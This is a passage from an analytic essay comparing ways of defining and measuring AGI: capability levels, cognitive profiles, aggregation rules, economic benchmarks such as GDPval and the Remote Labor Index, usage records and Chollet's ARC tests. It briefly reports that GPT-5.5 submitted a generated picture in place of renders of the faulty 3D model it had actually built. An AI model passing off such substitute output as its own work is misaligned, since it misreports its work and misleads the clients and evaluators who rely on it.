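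Their rating of DALL-E 2, an image generator from 2022, complicates this. They rated it Expert because its pictures were better than most people can draw, but added that it might be only Competent in practice because most users could not write prompts that produced its best results. They concluded that benchmarks should approximate deployed performance. The two positions are compatible if a test reproduces the conditions of use without requiring actual customers. For example, a laboratory could ask ordinary people to write the prompts. On this reading, evidence from real use can show that a system has an ability, though a system that nobody uses may have it too.

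The team also rates autonomy separately from capability, on a scale that runs from a human doing everything to an AI acting alone. People may reasonably give a capable system little autonomy. OpenAI's Charter, in contrast, includes "highly autonomous" in its definition of AGI. Aguilera Briones, who audited several families of AGI definition, credits the levels with stating exactly what role autonomy plays.

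### Five degrees of generality

The grid has five performance levels for AI but only two columns for breadth. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, call it a valuable starting point but object that generality comes in degrees and is not a binary property. Above a null value for systems that can do nothing, they propose five degrees:

- G.1: one task, such as a single game
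- G.2: a set of closely related tasks, such as board games
- G.3: several domains that draw on different abilities, such as language, logic and creativity
- G.4: the majority of human cognitive domains
- G.5: every human cognitive task in every domain

They rate AlphaGo, which plays only Go, at G.1 and ChatGPT-3.5 at G.3. AlphaZero, which also plays chess and shogi, would fit G.2. Morris and colleagues had to put AlphaGo and AlphaZero in the same narrow column, so the finer scale records a real difference between them.

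The generality scale is less helpful near the top. G.4 covers anything from 51% to 99% of domains, and the argument about AGI is largely about that range. No individual person could reach G.5. The scale also uses phrases such as "mastery" and "operate successfully" without attaching percentiles, which brings back the vagueness that the performance levels were meant to remove. The obvious fix is to report a degree of generality at each performance level. For example, a model might be at G.4 by the standard of an unskilled person but only at G.2 by the standard of an expert.

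### Google DeepMind's cognitive profiles

In March 2026 another Google DeepMind team, Burnell and colleagues, proposed ten faculties that a test of generality should cover. The team included Morris, Allan Dafoe and Shane Legg from the 2023 paper. Eight of the faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

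The proposed test has three stages. First, testers give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. They keep the tasks private so that developers can't train on them, and an independent party checks both the tasks and the results. A large sample of people then does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. Finally, the testers calculate the percentage of people the system beats on each faculty and plot the ten results as a profile.

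The paper gives no overall score, but it does interpret some patterns of results. A system below the human median on any faculty has a significant weakness and will probably struggle with some real-world tasks. A system above the median on all ten faculties matches at least half of the sample, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them (½ multiplied by itself ten times). They are related, so the true share is larger, but such a machine would still be more evenly capable than most people.

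This standard differs from the one in 2023. Morris and colleagues required a system to reach a given level of performance on most tasks, whereas Burnell and colleagues write that a system behind humans in even one faculty "cannot match the generality of human intelligence". The comparison group has also changed, from people with the relevant skill to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education.

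The team illustrated its method with invented systems and did not score any real ones. It found large gaps in the existing benchmarks for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, so the profile is still mostly a plan.

### Ten domains and a percentage

Hendrycks and colleagues did publish scores. They took their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built by giving people many tests and seeing which scores rose and fell together. If people who remember words well also tend to remember digits well, that suggests a shared memory ability. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities below it and narrow abilities at the bottom.

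The definition divides each broad ability's 10 points among narrower skills. The paper scored GPT-4, from 2023, and GPT-5, from 2025, as follows.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve an algebra or calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
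| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that fits fixed dates and flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a short list, then reverse it | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a grocery list from an earlier conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Spot what is missing from an object | 0 | 4 |
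| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech; repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible in 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

The scores for individual abilities are more informative than the total. GPT-5 scored full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for storing new memories. Both models scored 4 out of 6 for producing ideas quickly and 0 out of 4 for avoiding hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as facts.

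The definition specifies tasks rather than a fixed set of questions. Anyone can mark a model by hand, using the best tests available at the time. That makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers, but it also means two markers can reach different totals.

The project's website still cited the scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, and there do not seem to be published scores for models released in 2026. We can therefore infer little about current systems from the 57% figure. A new score would also leave out some of their progress, because GPT-5 already had all 10 points for mathematics and even GPT-6 Astra can't score higher there.

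The zero for memory is disputable because AI agents can keep notes in files, as Agüera y Arcas pointed out. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they are inefficient and fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. Testers can test memory over several days by giving a system a grocery list on Monday and asking for it on Friday. If the harness, the software around the model, has saved the list in a file, the system will pass even though the model has learned nothing.

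Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including any built-in tools. They admit that this is a little like saying a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator, and that a history test stops measuring memory if the system can search the internet. But a score for the model alone may describe something that nobody uses.

### Jagged profiles

Researchers call a profile like GPT-5's jagged because it combines very strong results with very weak ones. Jaggedness can also occur within a single ability. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes models that answer one prompt correctly and then give a confident wrong answer to another that looks almost the same. It cites a field experiment in which AI improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that seemed similar. A single percentile for "reasoning" would hide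 such differences, and a user who can't predict them will find it hard to rely on even a model that is very good on average.

Jagged profiles make partial success hard to interpret. As *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out, a system that beats people in 80% of domains could be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what the other 20% contains. The assessment also depends on how the scorer combines the results.

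### One system under four rules

A hypothetical system is tested on ten abilities, with results $x_1$ to $x_{10}$. It is at the 95th percentile on eight of them and at zero on the other two. The pass mark is the human median, the 50th percentile.

| Rule | Formula | Result | AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most abilities at the median | (number of $x_i \geq 50$) $/\,n$ | 8/10 = 80% | Yes |
| Average | $(x_1 + \dots + x_n)/n$ | 760/10 = 76 | Yes |
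| Geometric mean | $(x_1 \times \dots \times x_n)^{1/n}$ | 0 | No |
| Minimum | smallest $x_i$ | 0 | No |

The rules differ in how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. In an average, every point counts equally wherever it comes from. The geometric mean multiplies the results together, so a single zero wipes out everything else. The minimum ignores all the strengths. (Averaging percentiles is rough in any case, because going from the 98th to the 99th usually takes a much bigger improvement than going from the 50th to the 51st.)

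This system is above the 90th percentile on 80% of the listed abilities and fails to match an unskilled person on the rest. Under DeepMind's 2023 levels, it is Expert AGI (level 3) if "most" means more than half, but it isn't even Emerging AGI if "a very high percentage" means 90%. The verdict depends on the required percentage, which Morris and colleagues chose not to give.

On the Hendrycks scale the system would probably score 80%, since each strong ability would earn its full 10 points and no more. AGI requires 100%, which is possible only with full marks in every domain. The weakest domain therefore determines whether a system qualifies as AGI, and the average only measures progress. Hendrycks and his coauthors warn that the total can mislead. A system that scored 90% overall but zero for storing memories would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend reporting the whole profile of scores.

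*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) brings three of these rules into one formula:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{x_1^p + \dots + x_n^p}{n}\right)^{1/p}$$

Setting $p = 1$ gives the average. As $p$ approaches 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, and as $p$ falls towards minus infinity it becomes the minimum. Lowering $p$ makes strengths compensate less for weaknesses. The paper suggests calculating the score over a range of values of $p$, because the minimum rises only when the weakest ability improves. In the published scores, GPT-4 and GPT-5 both have a zero for storing memories, so both get zero under the geometric mean and the minimum, although GPT-5's total is more than twice as high.

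The geometric mean is also very sensitive to small changes in scores near zero. If the two weak abilities in the invented system rise from the 3rd percentile to the 4th, which users would probably not notice, its score goes from 48 to just over 50 and it passes.

*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) is stricter than all of these. It scores each family of abilities by the worst result on any set of tests within it, and a system reaches a level only if every family clears that level's threshold. The level it labels AGI also requires sustained self-improvement without human help, which neither DeepMind nor Hendrycks and colleagues require.

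Which rule is better depends on whether one ability can make up for another. A document translator can work without hearing, but a nurse who can't remember patients from one day to the next can't make up for it with excellent mathematics. Hendrycks and colleagues compare intelligence to an engine whose weakest part limits its power. This comparison supports a minimum rule for work that requires every ability, but much work requires only some of them. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to find out how a weakness in each faculty affects real tasks.

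Under a minimum rule, a blind person would also fail the test, because they would score little or nothing for visual processing, yet blind people clearly have general intelligence. Defenders of the rule can reply that they are defining a machine that matches a typical educated adult, not the least that general intelligence requires. In that case, a system could fail the test and still have general intelligence.

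### Changing the list

The same system can be tested against different lists of abilities. A second tester thinks the two weak abilities deserve more detail and splits each into six, so that "memory" becomes memory for stories, films, lists and so on. The system scores zero on all twelve. A third tester cares only about office work that needs neither of the weak abilities, and leaves them out.

| Rule | Original ten | Weak abilities split (20) | Weak abilities dropped (8) |
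|---|---|---|---|
| Share at the median | 80%: yes | 40%: no | 100%: yes |
| Average | 76: yes | 38: no | 95: yes |
| Geometric mean | 0: no | 0: no | 95: yes |
| Minimum | 0: no | 0: no | 95: yes |

Splitting an ability has the same effect as giving it more weight, and it reverses the result under the first two rules. Splitting doesn't change the minimum, because one zero has the same effect as several. But the minimum depends entirely on whether the weak ability is on the list.

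The published lists differ in these ways. Hendrycks and colleagues give memory three of their ten domains, while Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind have one memory faculty and put working memory under executive functions. Speed is a full domain in the Hendrycks score but is not one of DeepMind's ten faculties. Hendrycks and colleagues give understanding other people's beliefs 2 points out of 100, whereas DeepMind makes social cognition a whole faculty.

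These choices change the scores. Counting the three memory domains as one, with eight equally weighted domains in all, would raise GPT-5's score from 57% to 65% and GPT-4's from 27% to 29%. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth and say that other weightings could be reasonable.

### Compared with whom

The meaning of the invented system's 95th-percentile score depends on the group it was compared with. For example, a program that translates Portuguese into English might beat 95% of English-speaking adults, because few of them know any Portuguese, but only 20% of professional translators. It would look close to the top of human ability in a general sample but fall short of Competent on the 2023 levels.

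This makes the 2023 standard more demanding than its labels suggest. Competent AGI has to match the median translator at translating, the median accountant at accounting and the median programmer at programming, and no single person can do that across most cognitive tasks. The 2026 general sample is easier to beat on specialised skills, but it excludes adults who left school early, who also have general intelligence. Burnell and colleagues exclude them because many real-world tasks rely on abilities developed through formal education.

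Hendrycks and colleagues set full marks at the level of someone "highly proficient" who has mastered every tested area, rather than basing the target on a sample of people. This is a higher bar than having a degree, and plenty of well-educated adults would lose points for calculus or for repeating a rhythm. Burnell and colleagues complain that earlier efforts, including this one, lack robust comparisons with human performance. Without them, it is unclear whether an ordinary graduate would score 95% or 75%, and therefore how far below people GPT-5 was when it scored 57%.

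Measuring machines against people may also create some of the jaggedness, which *From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists as an open question. Compared with a pocket calculator, people are terrible at long division and very good at recognising faces, but nobody calls human intelligence jagged, because human ability is the scale. This can't explain all of the jaggedness, though, since a system that can't remember yesterday's conversation has a real limitation on any scale.

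### Who draws up the test

Aguilera Briones notes that the choice of benchmarks, the certification of results and future changes to the levels all remain linked to Google DeepMind, which also builds models. There is no agreed procedure for changing the levels. The independent checks that Burnell and colleagues propose would help catch faulty tests or inflated results, but they wouldn't settle which faculties belong on the list. A developer whose models have poor memory, for example, would benefit from counting memory as one faculty rather than three.

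The Hendrycks definition comes from a broader group. Its 33 authors are from universities, companies and research institutes, and include Marcus, who criticised the Noema essay, and Kevin McGrew, a psychometrician who helped develop the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model. This mix makes the list less likely to favour one company's models, but it doesn't show that a theory of human abilities is the right way to divide up a machine's abilities.

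### Human abilities and machine abilities

Psychologists group human abilities by how test scores vary across people. The groups might be different among AI models, which have a different structure and learn differently. Morris and colleagues had already warned that researchers must check whether psychological tests measure the same thing in computers as in people before using the tests as benchmarks.

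David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute tested part of this in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, published in April 2026. Krakauer collected scores for 39 models from 2019 to 2025 on 14 benchmarks, treating the models like people sitting an IQ test. More than half of the scores were missing, so the main analysis used the 19 models with results on all five core benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, coding and advanced science.

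The method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted total of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. If a model that does better on one benchmark always does correspondingly better on the rest, a single total captures all the variation. Krakauer's first component captured 90% of it, compared with a typical 40–60% for human tests. By that measure, Krakauer's models had a stronger general factor than people do.

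This is partly because newer models are better at everything. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the figure fell to 77%. It also fell between periods, from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 77% for those released in the next six months. Krakauer thinks developers had all been scaling up similar models and then began to specialise, for example in code or step-by-step reasoning. That is plausible, but each period contains only seven models. A further drop to 64% after September 2024 is based on only four models and four benchmarks. Krakauer's statistical checks did not confirm a second general factor.

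Krakauer then subtracted the common factor to see which benchmarks were still correlated. Competition mathematics correlated with advanced science, and school mathematics with coding. The Hendrycks battery puts both kinds of mathematics in one domain. With so few models, this only hints that a category that makes sense for people may combine abilities that vary separately in machines.

Krakauer also infers that models trade some abilities off against others, because most of the correlations that remain once the common factor is removed are negative, with an average of −0.24. This inference is weak because the five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the common factor, so what remains of a model's five scores has to add up to roughly zero. That alone pushes the average correlation to about −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25, even without trade-offs.

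The core benchmarks also consist of written questions and coding problems. None of them tests whether a model can store a memory, follow a film or repeat a rhythm, so a strong general factor among them is compatible with GPT-5's zero for memory storage. That zero, alongside full marks in mathematics, also supports Mitchell's warning that abilities that go together in people may not do so in machines. Hendrycks and colleagues have a stronger case for using the human theory as a checklist, with a separate test for each ability.

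## Judging by paid work and by what people use AI for

The makers of a cognitive test have to choose which abilities to include and how much each one counts. Judging by paid work leaves them less to decide, because employers and customers have already priced each task. OpenAI's Charter takes this approach, setting its threshold for AGI at "most economically valuable work". The computer scientist Nils Nilsson had earlier proposed, in 2005, judging machines by the share of ordinary human jobs they could do. His test is among those that AGI Society compares with GPT-6 Astra's results.

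### What the Charter definition leaves open

Testing the definition first requires deciding how to count work. Imagine an economy of 100 workers in three occupations. Each occupation has ten tasks that take up equal shares of the working day, and AI does some of these tasks better than the workers do.

| Occupation | Workers | Pay per worker | Tasks AI does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call-centre agent | 50 | £25,000 | 9 of 10 |
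| Accountant | 30 | £50,000 | 6 of 10 |
| Surgeon | 20 | £150,000 | 2 of 10 |

Whether AI outperforms people at "most" work here depends on the unit.

| What the tester counts | AI's share | Most? |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks on the list | 17 of 30, or 57% | Yes |
| Working hours | 67% | Yes |
| Wages | 46% | No |
| Jobs in which AI does most tasks better | 80% | Yes |
| Jobs in which AI does every task better | 0% | No |

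The word "valuable" suggests counting wages. In this economy surgeons earn 52% of all pay, so AI could take over all the work in the other two occupations and still account for less than half of all pay. Value might also mean profit, as in the $100 billion test that OpenAI once agreed with Microsoft. But a firm could earn that much by doing one small part of the economy's work extremely well.

The Charter definition doesn't exclude physical work, but nearly all the tests in use cover only work at a computer. It also uses the plural "systems", so a thousand narrow programs, each better than people at one job, might qualify together, though it would be odd to call them general intelligence.

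To apply the definition's comparison with humans, an employer would compare a system with whoever would otherwise do the job. In 2026 that person often uses AI, so better AI can improve the person's performance as well as the system's.

The Charter also requires a system to be "highly autonomous", which raises the question of how much human help it may have. Suppose a report takes a professional seven hours. With AI, the professional spends half an hour writing instructions and an hour checking the result, and has to write the report from scratch one time in four. The average time falls to 1.5 + 0.25 × 7 = 3.25 hours, less than half the original. Most offices would welcome this system, but it isn't autonomous, because a professional still has to instruct it, check its work and sometimes redo the report.

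Finally, the definition sets no limit on cost. A system that wrote a better report than a professional, but at ten times the fee, would count as outperforming humans even though hardly anyone would buy the report.

### Single deliverables: GDPval

GDPval is a benchmark that OpenAI built to cover a wide range of office work. OpenAI started from the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP and picked 44 occupations that people do largely on a computer. Experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in all, with an average length of seven hours. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment company has to prepare a quote for a customer from a price list and a set of international standards. According to the research group Epoch AI, a specialist sees the model's work and a human expert's work without labels, then picks the better one or calls a tie.

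The top score on GDPval in February 2026 was 74%, according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026). GPT-5.2 Pro, an OpenAI model, had beaten the human expert on 60% of the tasks and tied on 14%. People often treat 50% as parity with experts, which is slightly generous because both sides get credit for a tie, so two equally good experts who tied 14% of the time would each score 57%. GPT-5.2 Pro was comfortably above that too, so if "most economically valuable work" meant most GDPval tasks, AGI would have arrived by February.

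The tasks are much tidier than a job, though. Brand and Burnham point out that each one comes with all the information it needs, apart from what a web search can supply, and that the model gets a single prompt and produces a single set of files. The request never changes halfway through, and there are no company policies to follow. About 5% of the tasks also assume a date that has since passed, such as a request to analyse the energy market for the first half of 2025, which is probably easier with hindsight. The score also treats all losses alike, so a quote with a clumsy layout counts the same as a quote for a tenth of the right price.

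OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra includes no GDPval score. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1* ranks newer models using Elo ratings, as in chess. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866, nine points ahead of Muse Wonder, so it would win about 51% of their comparisons. The version that Brand and Burnham examined compared models only with each other and used another model as the judge. Such ratings show which model is ahead but can't show how any model compares with a professional.

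### Whole projects: the Remote Labor Index

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes a benchmark of 240 projects that clients paid freelancers to do through Upwork, an online marketplace, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. The averages are 28.9 hours and $632.60 because some projects are very large. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files and produces the work. Three evaluators then compare it with what the freelancer delivered and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the percentage of projects on which the agent's work passes.

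The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). By the following summer, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Scale Labs now lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.25% and GPT-6 Astra at 20.83%. If those percentages cover all 240 projects, as the figures suggest, the top two models differ by only one project, 51 to 50, so their order means very little, but the rise from 6 projects to 51 is large.

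Some of the improvement comes from a better setup. For the summer results, the testers gave each model more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project and a second AI agent that criticised drafts. They also raised the spending cap from $30 to $50, and to $150 for Fable 5. That seems fair, since a business would also set the model up properly. But $150 is three-quarters of the median project's price, so the client might not save much even if the work is accepted.

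The testers still rely on people to judge the work. For a project that included renders of a redesigned bathroom, GPT-5.5 built a malformed 3D model and submitted an attractive picture from an image generator instead of a view of that model. A judge has to open the 3D model to notice. An automated judge tried by the Center for AI Safety passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, whereas human evaluators passed 6.25%.

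The index is closer to real work than GDPval but leaves out much freelance work, including physical labour, projects whose results take months to appear, and anything that requires dealing with the client directly. An agent that scored 100% might still be unable to find out what a vague client wanted.

### Two scores from the launch of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI reported results on two other tests of professional work when it launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The model scored 41.4% on AutomationBench and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam.

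AutomationBench belongs to Zapier, which sells software for automating office work. In a post that eChai Ventures reproduces, Zapier says Astra's 41.4% is the highest score it has recorded and that Astra led in every domain. Zapier gives OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, 28.8%, while OpenAI's table gives it 18.1%, so Astra either raised the old score by less than half or more than doubled it. Different test settings might explain the gap between the two GPT-5.6 Sol scores, which is about as large as Astra's lead over Claude Fable 5.1 in OpenAI's table.

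Agents' Last Exam is a much broader test. According to Clauday's *Agents' Last Exam*, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, built its 1,490 professional tasks in 55 subfields with more than 250 industry experts. Astra's 59.3% is probably a mean score rather than the share of these tasks it can do. The benchmark has both measures, and the mean score runs higher than the pass rate, presumably because it gives partial credit. OpenAI doesn't label the measure in its table, but the table lists Claude Fable 5 at 48.7%, far above the 22.0% pass rate that The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%* gives for the same model.

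This matters a lot for paid work, because a client can't use 59% of a tax return. In the first published results, the systems passed an average of only 2.6% of the tasks in the hardest tier. Results also varied by field, from over 60% in computational mathematics and agriculture to under 30% in visual media and education. OpenAI gives no human score for either test, so neither result can show that Astra outperforms people, which the Charter definition requires.

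### Why the results are so far apart

In February 2026 the best score on GDPval was 74% and the best on the Remote Labor Index was 4%, though both compare AI's work with a professional's. The length of the projects probably doesn't explain the gap. The Remote Labor Index's freelance projects are about four times as long on average, but the Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse on the longer ones. Models failed at some jobs that a professional finishes quickly, such as transcribing music or trying out a real-time game, but took only minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would have taken a person hours.

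The type of output probably matters more. GDPval tasks mostly call for documents, spreadsheets and presentations, which language models handle well, while the freelance projects mostly call for visual or audio work. In the early rounds, the models also lacked suitable software, because the test computers ran Linux and Photoshop doesn't run on it.

Whole projects also have more parts that can go wrong. One of the public examples asks for a 3D model of a pair of earbuds and five animations of its features. If an agent had an 80% chance of getting each of the six items right, and the chances were independent, it would get all six right only 26% of the time (0.8⁶). Scoring the items separately would give 80%, but a client who needed the whole set would care about the 26%.

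So a high GDPval score is good evidence that a manager can give an AI system a well-specified office task and get usable work back. Brand and Burnham expect high scores on such tests to change jobs rather than remove them, with workers doing more delegating and checking. It is easier to show that progress has been broad. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 ratings from experienced workers on over 6,000 tasks from a US government list of occupations. They found that AI had improved gradually across many tasks, with little evidence of sudden jumps in a few. They chose text tasks that language models could attempt, so the result covers only that kind of work.

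### Task length and breadth

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures their time horizons. A model with a one-hour time horizon succeeds half the time at tasks that would take a skilled person an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR put the horizons of public models at up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025. It estimated that horizons double every 3.6 months, or grow tenfold in a year.

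These are largely software tasks, so the time horizon measures how long the tasks are, not how varied they are. A program that could write excellent software and do nothing else might have a horizon of a week. The 50% success rate is also lower than most employers would accept, and horizons shrink quickly when METR requires a higher one. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) reports that in May 2026 METR measured a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes at an 80% success rate for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

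A time horizon makes sense only if longer tasks are harder for AI. In January 2026, Anthropic reported this pattern in the use of its own model, Claude, which succeeded less often on tasks that would take a human longer. The freelance projects showed no such pattern. Both findings are plausible. Among tasks of the same kind, a longer one has more steps, and a model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete ten steps in a row 90% of the time but a hundred only 37%. But in a mixture of logos, floor plans and music, the kind of work can easily matter more than the number of steps.

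### What people use AI for

Usage records are the most direct evidence of how general AI is in practice, because they contain tasks that people brought themselves rather than tasks chosen by testers for a benchmark. Anthropic's Economic Index sorts conversations with Claude by task and occupation, with published results for hundreds of occupations. The June 2026 edition (Anthropic, 2026) also classifies what each conversation produced and adds a survey of users. Enterprise DNA (2026) reports that about half of the roughly 9,700 respondents thought AI could already handle at least 50% of their work tasks. All of them were Claude users, who presumably find it more useful than people who tried it and stopped.

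OpenAI has looked at a different kind of breadth. OpenAI's *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026) is a study of tasks outside a worker's own occupation, such as a programmer asking for marketing copy. 财联社's *OpenAI最新研究* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives the details. The researchers analysed more than 1.5 million work messages that people in the US sent to ChatGPT between April and July 2026. They also followed about 6,200 workers over time. Someone who had used ChatGPT for a particular task from another occupation had a 23.6% chance of using it for that task again the next month, compared with 8.4% for similar workers who hadn't. Among the workers they followed, tasks of this kind that the person had tried before rose from 13.1% of AI work activity in April to 25.9% in July. (Part of that rise may be automatic, because the list of things a person has tried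 can only get longer.)

Records of paid work and AI use are good evidence that one system is useful for many kinds of work. Narrow systems such as chess programs aren't used for such varied tasks. But a record of a request doesn't show that the answer was right, and users may return to a tool only because it is quicker than the alternative. The record also doesn't show that the system worked alone. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) reports that in 52% of use in Anthropic's January 2026 data, people worked with Claude on a task rather than handing it over, down from 57% a year earlier.

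Anthropic has tried to allow for quality. In the same January edition it estimated how much of an occupation Claude can do by weighting each task by its importance to the job and by Claude's success rate. In symbols, the share is roughly

$$\sum_i w_i \, c_i \, s_i$$

where $w_i$ is the importance of task $i$ as a fraction of the job, $c_i$ is 1 if people use Claude for the task and 0 if they don't, and $s_i$ is the success rate. If people use Claude for tasks that make up 80% of a job and it succeeds at each of them half the time, the share is 40%. Data entry clerks and database architects came out with large shares. This is probably the nearest thing to a working version of the Charter definition, though it still has no comparison with how often people succeed.

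Low use is even harder to interpret than high use. Anthropic found that people were using Claude for fewer tasks than a language model could in theory help with, which included 94% of those in computing and mathematical jobs. Claude may do some of the remaining tasks badly, but there are many other reasons for not using a system. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra with access switched off by default for large organisations, so employees there could not use it until an administrator turned it on. Astra also refuses to write working attacks on software, so a usage record would contain almost no sign of that ability, although Astra scored 100% on a test of it with its safeguards removed. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) adds that customers may want to deal with a person and institutions may need a person to be accountable. Habit and price also keep some people from using these systems.

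Aguilera Briones concludes that economic definitions of AGI can't be used to decide whether AGI exists without evidence that AI is substituting for labour. That is right if the definition concerns what AI has done to the economy, but a convincing trial would be enough if it concerns what AI could do, as Morris and colleagues would prefer. The Charter's wording allows either reading.

### A stricter definition

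The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, has written a definition that settles several of these points. It covers occupations that are mainly non-physical. As Lee summarises it, AGI has to outperform experts in the top 10% on 90% of the work, at no more than five times the cost of a person.

GPT-5.2 Pro's GDPval result would not come close to meeting this definition, because beating one professional on most tasks is much easier than beating nine out of ten on nearly all of them. In a survey in April and May 2026, the median expert expected AGI on this definition in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Although the definition is precise, a panel still has to vote on whether a system meets it. The experts gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI had arrived, and their 2050 date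 assumes that this happens.

The dates are late partly because the threshold is high, but the panel may also have underestimated the pace of progress. In the same survey, experts expected the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. METR measured Mythos at nearly 3.4 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

The wording of a question can move forecasts by decades. Aguilera Briones cites older surveys in which the median expert expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than workers by 2047, but full automation of labour did not reach even odds until 2116. If machines could do every task more cheaply, it is hard to see what would delay full automation for another 69 years. Respondents may think of a job as more than its tasks, or they may just answer differently when the question mentions jobs. By contrast, the investor Nathan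 Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* predicts "AGI 2027" without defining the term, and Lee points out that nobody will be able to mark that prediction right or wrong.

### Work that changes as AI takes it over

The best argument for using paid work as a test is that the people who set the prices, such as a client who can reject a floor plan, mostly don't care what counts as AGI. The results also help show whether AGI could do people's jobs, which is what many people most want to know about it.

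The main difficulty is that economically valuable work changes as AI improves. When a machine can do a task cheaply, the price of the task usually falls, and so does its share of economically valuable work. People move into work the machine still can't do, which then makes up more of the total. AI could therefore keep improving for decades without ever being able to do most economically valuable work.

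A tester could avoid this by fixing the list of jobs at a particular year, such as 2018, when OpenAI published the Charter. But the result would describe an economy that no longer exists, and narrow machines can eventually pass such a test without being AGI, just as tractors and combine harvesters have taken over most of the farm work of 1850.

Anthropic is an early example of the problem. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 interactive AI agents worked six times as many hours there as employees did. Output per person had risen, and even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees responded by building tools to keep track of the agents, and managers began to hire more for judgement and less for technical expertise. AI already does most of the work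 at Anthropic if work is measured in hours, but the company still has jobs that need people, many of whom now spend their time on supervision that hardly existed when OpenAI wrote its definition.

The freelance market is changing as well. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that clients were combining tasks in new ways and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours. The Remote Labor Index's 240 projects came from the same marketplace, so unless its makers keep replacing them, a rising score will be weaker evidence each year that AI can do the work clients are paying for.

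## A test of unfamiliar tasks: GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

How a system learned to draw floor plans matters for judging whether it is general, even if it doesn't matter to a client who buys one. A system that can learn a new task quickly is more likely to cope with work that nobody prepared it for than one that needed a million practice examples. ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games without instructions, is an attempt to measure that kind of learning. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with one harness (the software around the model) and 99.9% with another.

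### Skill that developers can buy

François Chollet, then at Google, later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which makes the ARC-AGI tests. His paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) argued that developers can give a system any level of skill at a single task by building in knowledge or adding training data. For example, a program could store millions of situations from a video game, each with a good move, and always play the move from the closest match. With enough entries, it would play that game superbly but be useless at a different one.

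Chollet's real example was OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of practice. It could handle only 16 of the game's 100 or more characters. Within days of its public release, ordinary players had found ways to beat it reliably.

This helps explain Mitchell's warning that an exam score means less for a machine than for a person. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have learned it, and could have learned something else. A chess program's skill may show only the intelligence of its programmers. Chollet thinks this explains the "AI effect", in which critics dismiss each new machine ability as not really thinking. In his view, the critics are right that skill at one task was never enough, even though they seem to keep changing their standard.

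### Learning efficiency as a definition

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns what it knows and what it experiences into new skills. The definition has five parts:

- Scope is the range of tasks under consideration. No system can learn everything, people included, so a comparison with people has to use tasks that people can learn.
- Skill is how well the system ends up doing a task.
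- Generalisation difficulty is how far the final test departs from the practice. Including it stops a system from earning credit for repeating what it practised.
- Priors are the relevant knowledge that a system starts with. Including them stops developers from earning credit for answers that they wrote in.
- Experience is the relevant new information that the system takes in while learning, which covers the 45,000 years of Dota 2.

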